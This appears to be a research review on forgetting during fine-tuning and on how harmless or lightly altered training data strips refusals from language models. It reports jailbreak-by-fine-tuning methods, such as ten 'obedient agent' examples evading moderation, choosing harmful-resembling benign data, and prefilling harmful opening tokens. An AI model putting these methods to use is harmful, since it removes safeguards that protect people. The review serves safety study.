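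The result with a million codes is strong evidence against limited room. It is weaker evidence against guessing, since a model can easily tell codes from names and could learn to guess only about codes. The interference theory also gets the amounts wrong if we take the similarities in the table literally. Total interference in the theory is the number of new facts times their average squared similarity to the old one. A million codes should therefore interfere at least 20 times as much as 10,000 spliced names, but they did less damage. The codes' similarity of 0.45 probably overstates their real overlap with the old fact, because activations for unrelated text often point in similar directions. Kaplan and colleagues claim only that their theory predicts the order of the losses, which it does when the number of new facts is fixed.

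Ordinary datasets do less damage than these artificial ones. Kaplan and colleagues trained the small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a synthetic instruction dataset. The model's accuracy on held-out facts fell by only 2.6 points, though it ended 7.4 points below the best level that any of their runs reached.

In the main experiment, a penalty on changes in the model's output probabilities cut the loss from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. Penalties on changes in the weights helped much less. This suggests that how much a model's outputs change matters more than how much its weights change.

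### Correct answers unlike the model's own

KL divergence measures how far outputs have moved. For two sets of probabilities $P$ and $Q$ over the same possible answers,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

It is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are the same, and it grows as $P$ puts more weight on answers that are improbable under $Q$. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ usually gives a different number.

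Suppose a question has two right answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C, and the original model gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. Training on a dataset where the answer is always B teaches the model to give B every time, so KL(new, original) is ln(1/0.1) ≈ 2.30. Reinforcement learning that rewards either right answer can eliminate C and keep A and B in their original proportions, at 0.8 and 0.2. Each right answer's probability doubles, so KL(new, original) is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Both new models are always right, but the one trained only on B has moved much further from the original.

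Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that this movement determines how much a model forgets. They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, with SFT in some runs and reinforcement learning in others. For mathematics and chemistry, the SFT answers came from stronger models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o. The reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers, without a KL penalty. They trained dozens of versions with different settings to compare the two methods at equal performance on the new task, and measured forgetting on six unrelated tests. Reinforcement learning left scores on those tests nearly unchanged. With SFT, the better a model did on the new task, the more it forgot, and this trade-off was steepest in mathematics. SFT on Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion weights gave the same trade-off.

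To look for the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues switched to a tiny network they could train hundreds of times. They first trained it to classify pictures of clothing and to label handwritten digits by parity, where any even number is a correct label for an even digit. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. One SFT dataset labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, while reinforcement learning rewarded any label of the right parity. Forgetting followed the same curve against KL for both methods. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each candidate measure explained.

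| Measured change | Variation in forgetting explained |
|---|---|
| KL(original, new) on the new task | 96% |
| KL(new, original) on the new task | 93% |
| Total variation, another distance between outputs | 80% |
| Weight change, weighted by Fisher information | 58% |
| Activation change | 52–55% |
| Weight change, unweighted sum | 34% |

In the language models, where the measurements were noisier, KL(original, new) explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the idea that reinforcement learning forgets little because it changes few weights. They found that the other weights stayed the same because the number format used in training rounded away small updates. With a finer format, every weight could change, and performance was the same.

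The correlation, though strong, could still have some other cause, so they also intervened on KL directly. They found the correct labels closest to the tiny network's original outputs and used those for SFT. The resulting network forgot even less than the one trained with reinforcement learning. On the chemistry questions, they separated two features of reinforcement learning, which trains on the model's own current answers and lowers the probability of wrong ones. Training on the model's own answers but rewarding only the right ones preserved old skills about as well as the full method. Lowering the probability of wrong answers while taking all the examples from elsewhere caused about as much forgetting as SFT. The benefit therefore comes from training on the model's own current answers.

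The paper uses KL in both directions. Its theorem shows that, under idealised conditions which real networks don't strictly meet, reinforcement learning ends at the fully correct model with the smallest KL(new, original), which is the direction used in the worked example. However, the best predictor of forgetting is KL(original, new). In the example this would be infinite for both new models, because they give C a probability of zero and the original gave it 0.5. If each zero probability is raised to 0.01, KL(original, new) is 3.20 for the model trained only on B and 1.61 for the one rewarded for either answer, so the model trained only on B still has the higher KL.

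Shenfeld and colleagues say they can't yet explain why a large change on a new task damages unrelated skills. The interference that Kaplan and colleagues found between similar facts is one possible explanation.

### A rival explanation

Chen and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but they doubt that KL is the reason. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, MMLU questions or Countdown puzzles. The answers used for SFT came from a much larger Llama model. The table shows the gain on the trained task and the average loss on other tasks, in percentage points.

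| Trained task and model | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | RLVR gain | RLVR loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, Llama 8B | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Instructions, Qwen 7B | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| MMLU, Llama 8B | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | -0.2 |
| MMLU, Qwen 7B | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Countdown, Llama 8B | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | -0.5 |
| Countdown, Qwen 7B | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | -0.3 |

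Two of the other tasks test whether the model refuses harmful requests, so these losses aren't purely losses of skill. But results were similar on a separate chat test, where Llama's win rate against GPT-4 fell from 41.6% to zero after SFT on Countdown and was 42.0% after reinforcement learning.

They explain this by measuring the model's distance from an ideal model that can do the new task and everything the original model could do. SFT minimises KL(ideal, model), which penalises the model for giving too little probability to any good answer. Reinforcement learning minimises KL(model, ideal), which penalises the model for producing bad answers but lets it abandon some good ones. From this, one would expect reinforcement learning to cause more forgetting.

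Chen and colleagues simulated SFT and reinforcement learning with bell curves representing old knowledge and the new task. When the model was a single curve, it had to leave the old position to reach the new one, and reinforcement learning lost slightly more of the old curve than SFT did (0.70 against 0.64 on their scale of overlap). When the model started with two curves, reinforcement learning moved the spare curve to the new task and barely changed the one covering old knowledge, while SFT lost 0.12. With reinforcement learning, the model did begin to forget when they moved the new task further away. A language model can already produce many kinds of answer, so it presumably resembles the two-curve case.

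The two papers agree that training on the model's own current answers protects old skills, but they disagree about how well KL predicts the damage. In Chen and colleagues' smaller models, KL(original, new) had a correlation of 0.52 with forgetting and so explained roughly a quarter of the variation. It clearly separated reinforcement learning from SFT but did not rank the SFT datasets by how much forgetting they caused. For example, one small Qwen model lost 14.0 points with a KL of 3.0 after training on its own answers to MMLU questions, and 11.9 points with a KL of 9.2 after training on the larger Llama's answers. The correlation may understate the link because it pools tasks on which KL differs by a factor of hundreds, and because each KL value is an estimate from only 100 examples.

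The run on the model's own answers also raises a problem for a simple reading of *RL's Razor*. Chen and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt from the original model and used the correct ones for SFT. In the worked example, such a dataset would contain A and B in a ratio of four to one, which is exactly the target with the smallest KL(new, original). Yet a small Llama model lost 34.6 points after SFT on data of this kind. Its measured KL was 39.3, against 4.1 after reinforcement learning, so training had moved the model far past its target, probably by fitting the particular sentences in the sample. Drawing fresh answers from the model before every pass removed most of the forgetting. So it isn't enough that the original model could have written the training answers, and they have to be updated as the model changes.

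### How much ability fine-tuning costs

Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent estimate in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They compared 19 fine-tuned models with their originals: eight for mathematics, eight for coding and three for estimating the nutrients in a meal. The fine-tuned models averaged 33.2 points lower on general abilities.

That average gives equal weight to 11 measures, two of which come from the three nutrition models that Tang and colleagues trained themselves. The share of replies in the user's language fell from 77.3% to 1.9%, and the rate at which the models detected messages unrelated to food fell from 98.8% to 22.6%. One of these models responded to "Hello, world!" with an amount of carbohydrate. Without those two measures, the average loss is 23.7 points.

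Many of the other losses are in following instructions and formatting answers. The mathematics models fell from 90.6% to 50.2% on school math problems in several languages, but that score depends on how the model introduces its answer. The same models rose from 11.3% to 56.0% on a difficult competition exam, so they are very unlikely to have lost the ability to do school arithmetic. The coding models fell from 95.9% to 62.2% on questions about a passage, which is harder to explain by format.

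Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, found much smaller losses in widely used models. To measure forgetting, they counted the questions that a model answered correctly before a training stage and wrongly after it, then subtracted the number expected from guessing. For example, if a model's score on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, guessing alone should account for about 2 points of apparent forgetting.

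Across almost 30 combinations of model and training, forgetting was mostly low to moderate. It was worst for questions about culture and general knowledge, while many models improved at mathematics and logic. Small sets of worked reasoning barely changed models that already followed instructions. Harmon and colleagues saw no clear difference between SFT and reinforcement learning, but they compared finished models that different teams had trained on different data, so this is weak evidence against the controlled experiments. Some models trained on code forgot a lot by this measure, but when the researchers read the answers, they found models giving a number where the test required a letter, or putting the answer inside Python code.

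Thede and colleagues tested seven models with up to 80 billion weights after training on legal or medical data. SFT lowered scores by an average of about 12.7%, while direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, lowered them by about 2.5%. The losses varied widely by model and by what was measured. On the legal data, SFT lowered knowledge and skill scores by 4.3% in Llama models and 11.3% in Gemma models, with little change in Qwen. Performance across languages fell by as much as 29.4% in Llama. The length and detail of Gemma's answers fell by 39.3%, which the study counts as forgetting, although a law firm might prefer shorter answers. Replacing the legal data with general instructions gave no consistent improvement, and larger models did not reliably forget less.

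Some fine-tuning does little damage to a model's existing knowledge and skills. In *LLM-Based Form Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning*, Chargeishvili (2026) taught an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write Form, an algebra language that particle physicists use and that hardly appears in pretraining data. Without documentation, the original model couldn't write a single working program on two of the tests. After LoRA training on 4,633 checked examples, the fine-tuned model got 97.7% of 664 computations exactly right. Its score fell by 2.6 points on MMLU and 1.5 on GSM8K, and by no more than 2.6 on any other general reasoning or coding test.

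LoRA is unlikely to be the whole reason, since Kaplan and colleagues found that models trained with it forgot old facts about as much as models given ordinary fine-tuning. Form's commands look very little like ordinary text or other programming languages, so under the interference theory, learning them should disturb little else. This explanation is a guess, because Chargeishvili didn't set out to test it. Also, the figures cover reasoning and coding, whereas the largest losses in Tang and colleagues' models were in following instructions and replying in the right language.

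### Erased or suppressed

A model that fails a test after fine-tuning may have lost the skill, or may still have it but no longer use it under an ordinary prompt. The cleanest way to check is to change only the prompt, because the weights stay the same and any skill that returns must still have been there. Harmon and colleagues report an example in models that were further pretrained on code. When asked who was president of the United States, such a model might answer and then continue with code that also contained answers. Including a few worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem.

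Repairs that change the weights or bring in another model are harder to interpret. When Thede and colleagues followed SFT with preference optimisation, the loss of instruction following in Llama models shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%, but the second stage used 126,000 preference pairs, enough to teach a skill again. Tang and colleagues recovered 94% of the lost general performance by having the original model write the final reply after seeing the fine-tuned model's answer. This is useful in practice, but it isn't evidence that the fine-tuned model kept anything, because the original supplies the missing skills.

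Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, repaired the fine-tuned weights without further training. For each weight matrix, they subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and split the difference into separate directions of change, each with a strength. They kept the strong directions, which they take to carry the new task, and deleted the weak ones, which they take to be noise from training. For a square matrix, the cutoff is about 2.9 times the median strength. They then added the remaining changes to the original weights to produce the repaired model.

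They tested the repair on two small models, each fine-tuned on seven tasks and evaluated on nine unrelated benchmarks. Of the 126 resulting scores, fine-tuning lowered 30 by at least three points and raised 55. On average, the repair recovered 81% of the losses, and it kept 97% of the accuracy on the trained task and 73% of the gains on the unrelated benchmarks. Simply blending the old and new weights recovered 76% of the losses but kept only 56% of those gains.

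The new skill therefore didn't require most of the damage. But deleting a change restores the original weights in that direction, so the repair can't show that the fine-tuned model still had the lost skills. Some of the deleted changes were also useful, since deleting them removed about a quarter of the incidental gains.

There is also evidence that the changes go deeper than the format of answers. Shenfeld and colleagues compared how models internally arranged random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training on an unrelated task, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. Models trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.94, while SFT models with about the same accuracy on the new task scored 0.56. This doesn't prove that the SFT models lost knowledge, though. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that some forgotten facts may still be in the weights, with only the means of recalling them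 damaged. They tested models by asking for each fact directly, which can't distinguish facts the model could no longer recall from facts that training had erased.

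## Harmless data that weakens refusals

In 2023, Qi and colleagues tested how easily fine-tuning could undo safety training and were the first to find that even harmless data can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's paid service, and Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model from Meta.

The experiments used three tiers of data. The openly harmful tier paired 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with answers that complied. The identity-changing tier had ten harmless conversations in which the model took on the identity of a totally obedient agent and carried out the user's requests. The ordinary tier consisted of three public instruction datasets: Alpaca, which has about 52,000 examples; Dolly, a similar set written by people; and LLaVA-Instruct, which has questions about pictures. The table gives the attack success rates on the 330 test requests.

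| Training data | Passes through the data | GPT-3.5: before | GPT-3.5: after | Llama-2: before | Llama-2: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 5 | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 5 | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| 10 identity-changing examples | 10 | 0% | 87.3% | 0% | 68.2% |
| Alpaca | 1 | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | 1 | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |
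| LLaVA-Instruct | 1 | not tested | not tested | 0% | 18.8% |

Training GPT-3.5 on ten harmful examples cost Qi and colleagues less than $0.20 and removed most of its refusals. Training on ten examples that gave the model the identity of an obedient agent did nearly as much damage, and none of the moderation tools they tried flagged any of those examples. They also put the agent's instructions in front of every test question, but the original models refused under the same instructions, so the training made the difference.

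Ordinary data did much less harm, but GPT-3.5's rise from 5.5% to 31.8% after fine-tuning on Alpaca is still about as large as the invented insurer's. Both models' refusals weakened more on malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than on other subjects. Further passes through Alpaca didn't reliably increase the harm, perhaps because an overfitted model gets worse at answering requests, including harmful ones.

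### Newer models

*Safety Offset Learning* (Jesson Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models on similar data. The next table gives the average harmfulness of the models' answers to 520 harmful requests after 300 training steps, on a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help).

| Model | Ordinary Alpaca | Identity-changing data | Openly harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.04 | 1.26 | 4.74 |
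| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.13 | 1.00 | 4.64 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.00 | 1.07 | 4.59 |

Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.01 before any fine-tuning, so Alpaca had almost no effect on it. Openly harmful data removed these models' refusals about as thoroughly as it removed Llama-2's.

Longer training on ordinary data lowers safety much further. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Xiao Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples for ten passes. In batches of eight, that is 6,250 steps, about twenty times as many as in Jesson Wang and colleagues' experiment. The model's safety rating, given by a reward model (a model trained to score answers), fell from about 5 to below 1. With Alpaca, the rating ended at 3.8 after training on 3,000 examples and at -0.3 after training on 50,000. But Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that refusals can collapse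 after only 100 harmless examples while general ability falls mildly, so training length isn't the whole explanation.

Fine-tuning's effect on safety also varies among released models. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares medical models with the general models they came from. UltraMedical was consistently safer than its original model, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs. The developers of the four models used different data and training methods, so the comparison doesn't show which of these mattered.

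### Which harmless examples do the most damage

Some harmless examples may do far more damage than others. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, tested whether the most damaging ones are those that most resemble harmful data. They removed openly harmful entries from Alpaca and Dolly by keyword, then used Llama-2-7B-Chat to rank the rest in two ways. The representation ranking compares the model's activations at the end of each response with its activations for harmful examples. The gradient ranking uses Ren and colleagues' product of gradients to estimate whether training on an example would move the weights in the same direction as training on a harmful answer, and away from the direction of training on a refusal.

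They fine-tuned the model on 100 examples at a time and had GPT-3.5 judge its answers to 520 harmful requests. The attack success rates below are averages of five runs.

| 100 training examples | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| Most similar to harmful data, by representation | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| Most similar to harmful data, by gradient | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| Least similar to harmful data, by gradient | 3.8% | 17.5% |

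Fine-tuning on one hundred openly harmful examples gave 65.8%, so the worst harmless examples in Alpaca did at least as much damage. Many of the selected examples were lists, bullet points or mathematics, and even randomly chosen mathematics problems weakened refusals more than randomly chosen instructions did. Answers to harmful requests are often lists of steps, so the selected examples may resemble them partly in format.

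Resemblance to harmful data can't be the full explanation. When He and colleagues ranked the Dolly examples by gradient similarity to harmful data, without considering refusals, fine-tuning on the 100 most similar examples gave an attack success rate of 4.9%, while fine-tuning on the 100 least similar gave 47.9%. They suspect that some other property of the examples also matters but did not identify it.

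In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for outliers, which are examples with an unusually strong effect on the model's weights. Over 90% of the 100 strongest outliers had very short answers. Training on such answers weakened the model's refusals but also made it terse. When they asked a model trained on one-word answers to recommend an addictive medicine, it replied with only the name of a drug.

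They then adjusted the score so that it no longer favoured short answers. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 outliers from Alpaca raised its average harm score on Qi and colleagues' 330 requests from 1.18 to 3.47, and 100 outliers from Dolly raised it to 3.71. With random examples from the same two datasets, the score was 1.13 and 1.21. Outliers selected with Llama-2-7B-Chat also weakened refusals in four newer models of similar size and in Llama-2 models with up to 70 billion weights.

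All this training also made the model less useful. Its score on a general chat test fell from 5.40 to 3.85 after training on the Alpaca outliers and to 3.48 after training on the Dolly outliers. Random examples lowered the score further, to 3.61 for Alpaca and 2.91 for Dolly, but did not weaken refusals.

### Scoring every example

He et al. and Guan et al. picked out the worst hundred examples, while Xiao Wang et al. tried to rank whole datasets. They trained one copy of a model on unsafe answers and another on preferences for safe ones, and used the resulting weight changes to define a dangerous direction and a safe direction. When they fine-tuned the original model on harmless data, its weights moved steadily in the dangerous direction and hardly at all in the safe one. An example's risk score is how far one training step on it would move the weights in the dangerous direction, minus how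 far it would move them in the safe direction.

To test the score, they trained a separate model on each of five groups of 1,000 examples, from the highest-ranked to the lowest. They did the same with earlier rankings and with a ranking by a reward model, which rates only how unsafe an example's text is. The table gives the share of unsafe answers from Qwen3-8B after training on Dolly.

| Ranking method | Riskiest group | Second | Third | Fourth | Safest group |
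|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight drift | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
| He and colleagues, representation | 9.6% | 16.4% | 52.2% | 27.6% | 25.6% |
| He and colleagues, gradient | 3.5% | 28.9% | 38.7% | 22.4% | 15.6% |
| Guan and colleagues | 48.4% | 34.7% | 7.3% | 36.4% | 20.9% |
| Reward model | 59.8% | 14.9% | 4.6% | 13.8% | 5.5% |

Xiao Wang and colleagues repeated this with Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-7B, the Alpaca dataset, and two versions of the dangerous direction. The drift score put the five groups in the right order in 10 of 12 cases. The gradient ranking from He and colleagues did so in one of six, and their representation ranking and Guan and colleagues' score did so in none. A middling score from these earlier methods is therefore a poor guide to an example's risk, though this doesn't refute the earlier papers, whose claims were about the top hundred examples. Drift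 scores from the 8-billion-weight Qwen model also worked for larger models. The share of unsafe answers fell from 55.1% in the riskiest group to 7.1% in the safest in a 14-billion-weight model, and from 28.9% to 2.0% in a 32-billion-weight one.

The reward model did surprisingly well for a method that uses no information about the model being trained. Across the six combinations of model and dataset, the gap between its riskiest and safest groups averaged 43.8 points, compared with 49.9 for the drift score. This suggests that some of the most damaging examples in Alpaca and Dolly aren't entirely harmless. In Jesson Wang and colleagues' audit, the safety classifier Llama Guard flagged 0.6% of a cleaned version of Alpaca. At that rate, the full dataset would contain about 300 flagged examples, and Qi and colleagues needed only ten harmful ones to remove most of GPT-3.5's refusals. However,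 some of the flags are probably false alarms, and He and colleagues still measured an attack success rate of 34.6% after training on all of Alpaca with openly harmful entries removed. But their keyword filter could have missed some harmful entries, and they also removed Alpaca's own examples of refusals, which might have helped protect the model.

The worst examples for one model can also be fairly harmless for another. Jesson Wang and colleagues trained their three newer models on 100 Alpaca examples selected by He and colleagues' method. The models' average harm scores on 520 requests were 1.04, 1.20 and 1.59, compared with about 4 for Llama-2 on the same requests.

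They argue that harmless data weakens refusals when it contains prompts the model initially refused. Training teaches the model to answer these prompts, and the change can carry over to harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B refused only 2% of the 100 selected prompts before training, so it had few refusals to unlearn. Scores rose to between 2.08 and 2.82 with harmless datasets containing many prompts that the models wrongly refused. If they are right, a company that fine-tunes an overcautious model to answer innocent questions should retest it on harmful ones.

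### Length, toxicity and variety of words

Scoring single examples requires access to the model's weights. Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Accidental Vulnerability*, looked for warning signs in the text of whole datasets. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on Alpaca, on three small specialist datasets (electrical engineering, law and cybersecurity) and on two openly harmful ones, stopping each run at the same training loss. They then attacked the models with three automated methods that search for wording that makes a model comply with a harmful request.

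| Training data | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.8% |
| Engineering | 20.0% |
| Alpaca | 20.4% |
| Law | 21.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 21.7% |
| Harmful, first dataset | 42.5% |
| Harmful, second dataset | 61.7% |

The increases after training on harmless data are tiny. The percentages are consistent with a test of 80 requests under each attack, or 240 attempts in total, so the law model complied seven more times than the original and the engineering model three more times. Differences that small could easily be due to chance. General ability also hardly changed. MMLU scores stayed within about 0.1 points of the original model's after training on any of the four harmless datasets.

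Attack success was higher for datasets with longer responses (rank correlation 0.71), more toxic prompts (0.71), more toxic responses (0.70) and more varied vocabulary in the prompts (0.61). It was lower for datasets with more varied vocabulary in the responses (-0.71) and a more positive tone in the prompts (-0.66).

Pandey and colleagues call these correlations statistically significant, but they had only six datasets. Their p-value of 0.0009 for response length assumes 18 independent observations, presumably because they counted each dataset once for each attack. With six, the same correlation has a p-value of about 0.11. The two harmful datasets, which are toxic by design, also account for nearly all the variation in attack success. Response length and word variety have exactly opposite correlations, which is unsurprising because longer texts repeat more words, so the study can't separate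 their effects.

To test whether a feature was a cause, the researchers removed the fifth of the examples most extreme on that feature and trained again. Attack success fell by 5.56% with the cybersecurity data. With one of the harmful datasets, it fell by 14.89% when they chose which examples to remove by prompt tone and by 8.51% when they chose by response length. Without a comparison run that drops a random fifth, it's unclear how much of the fall came from the feature and how much from having less data.

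The July 2025 version of the paper instead uses a mediation analysis to estimate how much of a feature's effect passes through changes in the model's activations. It attributes 93% of the effect of toxic prompts to these changes, but only 10% of the effect of toxic responses. The analysis relies on the same six datasets and on an assumed causal diagram. The total effects of all six features have p-values between 0.039 and 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Toxicity is a plausible cause given the effects of openly harmful data, but the evidence on length and word variety is too weak to guide the choice of data.

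### Models that listen

Speech allows a further test of similarity, because a harmless recording can resemble a harmful one in what the speaker says or in how it sounds. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) used four harmless audio datasets to fine-tune three models that take spoken input. The largest effect was in Kimi-Audio, which complied with 4.62% of 520 spoken harmful requests before fine-tuning and 87.12% after training on the quarter of a question-answering dataset closest in meaning to harmful requests. After training on a random quarter, it complied with 5.38%.

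The most damaging kind of similarity depended on the model. For Kimi-Audio, it was similarity of meaning. For Qwen2.5-Omni, similarity of sound was more damaging than similarity of meaning (23.46% against 9.42%, from a starting rate of 0.19%). For Audio Flamingo 3, similarity of sound did no damage, while combined similarity of sound and meaning did slightly more than similarity of meaning alone. Roh and colleagues attribute these differences to how each model converts sound before passing it to the language model. Some models compress the sound heavily and lose details of the voice, while others pass most of it on.

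The 87% figure is an extreme case. On another set of harmful requests, the same Kimi-Audio model's compliance rate rose from 14.16% to only 26.30%. Results were also erratic when the training recordings were selected at random, with a compliance rate of 2.88% after training on half the dataset and 32.69% after three quarters. When Roh and colleagues chose the recordings furthest in meaning from harmful requests, Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3 mostly became safer than before fine-tuning, but Qwen2.5-Omni still got worse. A written instruction to refuse harmful requests brought the compliance rates of badly affected models back to nearly zero on the main test, so these models had not lost the ability to refuse.

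### Are the answers really harmful?

All these studies depend on automatic judgements of which answers are unsafe. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that such judgements can fail badly on fine-tuned models. They also argue that researchers often choose training settings arbitrarily instead of training until the model is good at its task. They fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on five harmless datasets for five passes each, using four LoRA settings. After every pass, they tested the models on 1,840 harmful questions from four benchmarks.

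Harm typically rose in the first pass or two and then fell. By the end, both 8-billion-weight models were about as safe as at the start, and only the smallest Llama was less safe on average. Accuracy on the trained task was generally highest after the last pass, so a developer would probably release the later, safer version. The next table shows the share of answers that Llama Guard classified as unsafe for the most accurate version of each model. It omits Alpaca, which has no standard measure of accuracy.

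| Training data | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4% | 5.1% | 27.0% | 6.8% |
| School mathematics | 11.2% | 6.9% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| Science questions with reasoning | 10.8% | 3.6% | 14.2% | 5.7% |
| Science questions, one-letter answers | 10.7% | 6.5% | 48.7% | 35.8% |
| True-or-false questions | 17.1% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 7.1% |

The two alarming figures are for Qwen models trained to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter. These models often answered harmful questions with a single letter too, and Llama Guard classified many of those answers as unsafe. It also classified as unsafe a reply of "FALSE" from a Llama model, trained on true-or-false questions, to a request for help in destroying evidence of a murder. Among fine-tuned versions of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the less a version's answers resembled normal text, the more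 often Llama Guard classified them as harmful. The 48.7% figure therefore includes many answers that would be of no use to anyone.

Other choices of measurement also changed whether fine-tuning appeared to make a model less safe. After training on school mathematics, the larger Llama looked safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another. In the smallest Llama, the share of harmful answers often fell between the first and fifth training pass, while a separate judge found the model complying with more requests. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) notes that lists of refusal phrases miss refusals in fine-tuned models, and miss more in some models than in others because the style of the answers varies.

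These results cast the most doubt on small or moderate rises in harm after training on ordinary data. Qi and colleagues tested models after one pass through Alpaca or Dolly, about when Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw harm peak, so Qi's figures may overstate the harm in a fully trained model. Incoherent answers probably don't explain those figures, because Alpaca and Dolly mostly teach full replies and an answer counted as harmful only if GPT-4 gave it the worst score. The evidence from Guan and colleagues' unadjusted outliers looks weaker, because one-word answers are hard to judge and of little use to a criminal.

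Xiao Wang and colleagues got their percentages from the same version of Llama Guard that misjudged the one-letter answers, so some of the differences between their groups could reflect odd answers rather than harmful ones, although they designed the drift score not to favour examples with short responses. With longer training, they saw safety fall over ten passes, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw it recover within five. The learning rate was 40 times higher in the runs that recovered, but neither team tested whether that was the reason.

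The objection hardly affects the results for openly harmful data, which raised harm scores above 4.5 in models from three families under different judges. The difference He et al. found between selected and random examples also holds up fairly well for Llama-2. They instructed their judge to mark down vague or repetitive answers, and 71% of answers still counted as giving full help after training on selected examples, compared with 13% after training on random ones. With the selected examples, 94.6% of answers contained no refusal phrase, so nearly a quarter neither refused nor gave full help.

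An incoherent answer doesn't show that a model's refusals have survived, either. A model that replies "C" to a request for a poison has not refused, and it might pick the harmful option if someone rewrote the request as a multiple-choice question. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest rewriting safety tests in the format of the trained task, which would check for this.

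## Why refusals fail before skills do

Fine-tuning on harmless data can remove most of a model's refusals while leaving much of its knowledge in place. Guo and colleagues measured both losses in two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They gave some copies extra safety training on 256 or 10,000 examples, and those copies then gave no unsafe answers to the 330 harmful requests that Qi and colleagues wrote in 2023. Guo and colleagues next trained every weight on Alpaca examples for five passes, which takes only 25 steps with 100 examples.

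| Starting model | Attack success: before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 | MMLU: before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% | 66.5% | 52.5% | 30.6% |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 63.1% | 47.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3% | 69.7% | 50.6% |
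| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 69.4% | 74.0% | 70.9% | 49.3% |
| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 67.5% | 57.6% | 73.7% | 68.7% | 48.5% |

Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as mild, which is fair for Qwen. It lost 3 to 5 points after 100 examples, but Llama lost 14 to 16, at least 30% of its margin over the 25% expected from guessing. After 5,000 examples, Llama was close to guessing. Refusals fail first, but skills also decline if training continues long enough. The collapse also depends on the training method. With LoRA, the same 100 examples left the standard Llama model at 2.4% and the copy with 256 safety examples at 24.5%.

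### The opening words

An older explanation is that refusals depend mostly on the first few words of a response. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they forced the pretrained Llama-2, which had no safety training, to begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, since pretraining already teaches a model how a refusal continues. When they started the safety-trained model's reply with five tokens of a harmful answer, it gave a harmful answer 42.1% of the time. Alignment training can therefore succeed by changing little more than the opening words, and most of the KL divergence between the aligned and pretrained models was in the first few tokens.

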